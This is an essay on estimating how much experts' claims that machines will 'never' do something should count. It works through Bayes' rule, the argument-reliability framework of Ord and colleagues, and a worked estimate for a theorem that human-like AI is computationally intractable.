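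Researchers could turn each claim of "never" into a series of dated claims, such as "not by 2030" and "not by 2040". Each time a deadline passed without a success, the sceptic would get credit for a correct prediction. The researchers would also have to report how many claims had not yet been proved wrong.

Suppose researchers followed 100 claims of impossibility for an average of 20 years each, and machines refuted 30 of them. That is 30 failures in 2,000 years of observation, or 1.5% a year. At that rate, a new claim of the same kind would have about a 74% chance of surviving for 20 years. The rate could change, though. It would rise if machines began to improve faster, and fall if machines did the possible tasks first and left mostly impossible ones.

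The database of AI predictions that Armstrong and colleagues used is not a sample of this kind, because its compilers searched online, often decades after the predictions were made, and could find only those that somebody had thought worth preserving.

### How much an expert's "never" should count

Suppose that experts say "never" about 90% of impossible feats and about 50% of possible feats that nobody has achieved yet. If 20 out of 100 feats are impossible, the numbers are as follows.

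| | Experts say "never" | Experts do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Possible but not yet achieved | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Before we know what the experts think, the chance that a given feat is impossible is 20%. If they say "never", the feat is one of the 58 in the first column, of which 18 are impossible. The chance rises only to 18/58, or about 31%. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

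P(impossible | "never") = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

The experts' opinion has little effect because they so often rule out feats that are possible. If they ruled out only 5% of possible feats, their "never" would raise the probability of impossibility to about 82%. A list of failed predictions doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, because it leaves out the possible feats that experts didn't rule out.

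In this example, we learn much more when the experts do not say "never" than when they do. Only 2 of those 42 feats are impossible, so the chance that a feat is impossible falls from 20% to about 5%. This agrees with the less-quoted half of Clarke's law, that a distinguished scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right.

Now suppose that machines achieve 30 of the 40 possible feats that the experts had called impossible. All 30 settled claims will be false, but 28 claims will remain unsettled, and 18 of those, or 64%, will be true. The machines' successes will have removed many of the false claims, so the remaining ones will deserve more trust than they did at the start.

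Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their opinions independently. With the rates above, ten independent denials would raise the probability of impossibility from 20% to about 99%. If nine of the experts were repeating the tenth, the probability would rise only to 31%, the same as after a single denial.

### When the "never" comes with an argument

If an expert gives an argument, we can examine it instead of relying only on the expert's record. Three researchers at Oxford, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a way to do this. They were concerned with scientific reports that give a tiny probability for a catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Such a report gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is:

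P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

For a claim about machines, X can mean that the feat is possible, and A that the argument against it is sound and applies to that feat. If A is true, the feat is impossible, so P(X|A) and the first term are both 0. The chance that the feat is possible is then the chance that the argument fails times the chance that the feat is possible if the argument fails.

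Suppose we give the argument a 30% chance of being sound and applicable, and the feat an 80% chance of being possible if the argument fails. Then the feat has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance of being possible. If we are instead 99% sure of the argument, that chance is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8%.

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in it, but in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the same conclusion with the help of a computer.

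When an argument fails, we should return to what we would have believed without it. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that shows one candidate is almost certain to win. If the model turns out to be broken, we are back to our earlier estimate of the candidate's chances. The essay also points out that if we are 99% sure an argument is sound, it can make the opposite of its conclusion at most about a hundred times less likely, however certain the conclusion would be if the argument were sound.

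X does not account for timing. A feat might have a 56% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, a 20% chance of happening by 2035. Its overall chance of happening by 2035 would then be about 11%.

People often make these probabilities up, and two people with different intuitions will get different answers. But they can see what they disagree about if they write the probabilities down. For example, two people may both reject "never", one because the argument looks weak and the other because the feat looked easy to begin with.

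### Errors in theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be wrong, the model may not represent the real situation well enough, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculation. If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two, then:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

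In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, which seemed too short a time for evolution as Darwin described it. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive elements produce heat inside the Earth. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the failure was in the model. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had ignored a reaction of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, and the explosion released 15 megatons.

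Simple slips are common too. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues also estimate from retractions that at least 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers contain a serious flaw. The real rate is probably higher, since journals retract a paper only if somebody notices the flaw.

Arguments about what machines can't do usually fail because their theorems, though correct, describe a different machine or task from the one people care about. The theorems on one-layer perceptrons and on the worst cases of protein folding are examples. Armstrong and colleagues give another example, the "No Free Lunch" results, from which Bruce Edmonds concluded that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. This doesn't rule out a machine that does better than any human in every situation a human will ever meet.

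Past failures can lower a reader's confidence in a new argument for impossibility. Suppose a reader gives the argument a 99% chance of having an adequate theory, a 99% chance of having no mistakes in the calculation, and a 90% chance of describing the right task. P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, is then about 88%. If the feat would have an 80% chance of being possible were the argument unsound, its overall chance is about 9%. The reader then learns that half of all similar arguments described the wrong task, and lowers the 90% to 50%. P(A) falls to 49%, and the feat's chance of being possible rises to 41%.

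The record of past failures is almost irrelevant to the halting problem. If the task is exactly the one that Turing's theorem rules out, the claim of impossibility can be wrong only if the proof is wrong, and mathematicians have been checking the proof for ninety years. Bar-Hillel's mistake about translation gives us no reason to doubt it. For a new proof that runs to hundreds of pages, the relevant record is how often such proofs contain errors.

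A second argument can make a conclusion more reliable if it does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 70% chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 9%. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, used this approach. It argued that any black holes the machine made would quickly evaporate, and that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, which a dangerous one would have to do. It added that even if both arguments were wrong, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Landgrebe and Smith also give many reasons why nobody can model the human mind, but these are not independent arguments against intelligent machines, because they all assume that engineers would need such a model.

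### Choosing the reference class

Anyone who says that half of similar arguments failed has to decide which arguments are similar. Armstrong and colleagues complain that people who generalise from a group of cases rarely justify the grouping beyond saying that the cases look alike.

They suggest testing such patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still be there. They apply this test to the economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the dates of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to predict the next one. A different climate or a shortage of coal in Europe could easily have moved those dates, so the pattern looks partly accidental. Moore's law does better, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it.

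The failed claims about machines do badly on this test, because the claims about translation, driving and conversation might all still be unrefuted without programs that learn from data. It is therefore better to group claims by the reasons behind them than by whether they use the word "never".

Arguments from computational difficulty are stronger for some tasks than for others. Natural proteins turned out to be much easier than the worst cases. But banks rely on encryption that nobody has publicly broken with an ordinary computer, although people have had a strong motive to try for decades. The two cases differ because designers of encryption deliberately choose hard problems, whereas evolution tends to remove proteins that do not fold reliably. A forecaster should therefore ask whether design or selection has made the task easy or hard.

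*Patently Impossible*, an article on American patent law, argues that examiners who doubt that an invention can work often rely on subjective impressions, which count especially against inventions from new fields and from fields with a poor record. The patent office and the courts have also kept rejecting some kinds of invention long after they became possible. The article recommends examining instead whether the inventor has explained the invention in enough technical detail, which would reveal either its merit or its fatal flaw. A reference class is most useful before such details are available and should count for less afterwards.

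### The opposite error

An inventor selling a perpetual-motion machine can argue that experts were wrong about flight and Moon rockets, so they may be wrong about this machine too. They may be, but none of the past failed predictions involved a machine that created energy from nothing.

No argument is completely certain, so P(X) is never quite zero, but this helps the inventor little because both factors in the formula can be very small. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the law of conservation of energy fails in a way that would allow such machines. This particular machine would still have to exploit the failure. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of working.

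Ord and colleagues discuss a related worry, that their method would forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil because nobody can rule out a disaster. They reply that if there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and these remote possibilities cancel out.

The formula also corrects overconfident promises. Suppose machines have a 99% chance of doing a task by 2035 if a trend continues, but only a 30% chance if it does not. If there is a 20% chance that the trend will not continue, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 85%. Similarly, if an argument for impossibility is shown to be wrong, the chance that the feat is possible becomes P(X|not A), which may be high or low.

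### A test case: human-like AI from data

van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that creating human-like or human-level AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Guerzhoy disputes this. The method above can be used to see how much their theorem should change anyone's mind.

The claim must first be one that events could refute. van Rooij and colleagues call existing systems that seem human-like "decoys", and if they can say the same of every future system, no success will count against their claim. Popper allowed scientists to protect a theory from an awkward result if their explanation led to new tests. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet had to be, and found Neptune. Calling a system a decoy is likewise a fair defence if one also names a test that the system will fail and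 a real human-like AI would pass.

People can't settle whether the feat has already happened without an agreed test. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* presents an article in which the philosopher David Danks and his co-authors argue that it has, by reasonable standards, and some of the blog's readers object. So let X be the claim that engineers can use machine learning to build, by 2050, a system that passes a test of human-like behaviour that both sides have approved in advance.

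Nearly all specialists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, so we might give the theory behind the proof a 97% chance of being correct. The paper has passed peer review, so we might give its derivation 90%.

The argument's weak part is its match with the real task. As Guerzhoy showed, the proof works only if the learning method has to handle every source of data, and the same reasoning would rule out things machines already do. This could be called a gap in the derivation instead of a fault in the model, but it lowers P(A) either way. The formal standard of success is also extremely low. According to *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), another version of Guerzhoy's paper, a system can meet it even if its margin over chance shrinks as fast as 1/n^d, where n is the size of the input and d is any fixed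 number. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, the margin is one in a million. Language models do so much better than this that the theorem probably doesn't describe the task their developers face.

For these reasons, 10% seems generous for the match. P(A) is then 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 9%. If X had a 50% chance based on the rest of the evidence, the theorem would lower that to about 46%. With 90% for the match instead, P(A) would be about 79% and the chance of X about 11%.

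Past failed claims of impossibility should have only a small effect on this estimate. Claims that machines would never play chess or translate are a poor comparison because no theorem supported them. Arguments that apply a worst-case theorem to a natural task are a better comparison, and the one about protein folding failed for much the same reason Guerzhoy gives here. But that is only one case, and his objections would be just as good without it.

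A repaired proof that relied on some real feature of human behaviour would deserve a much higher figure for the match.
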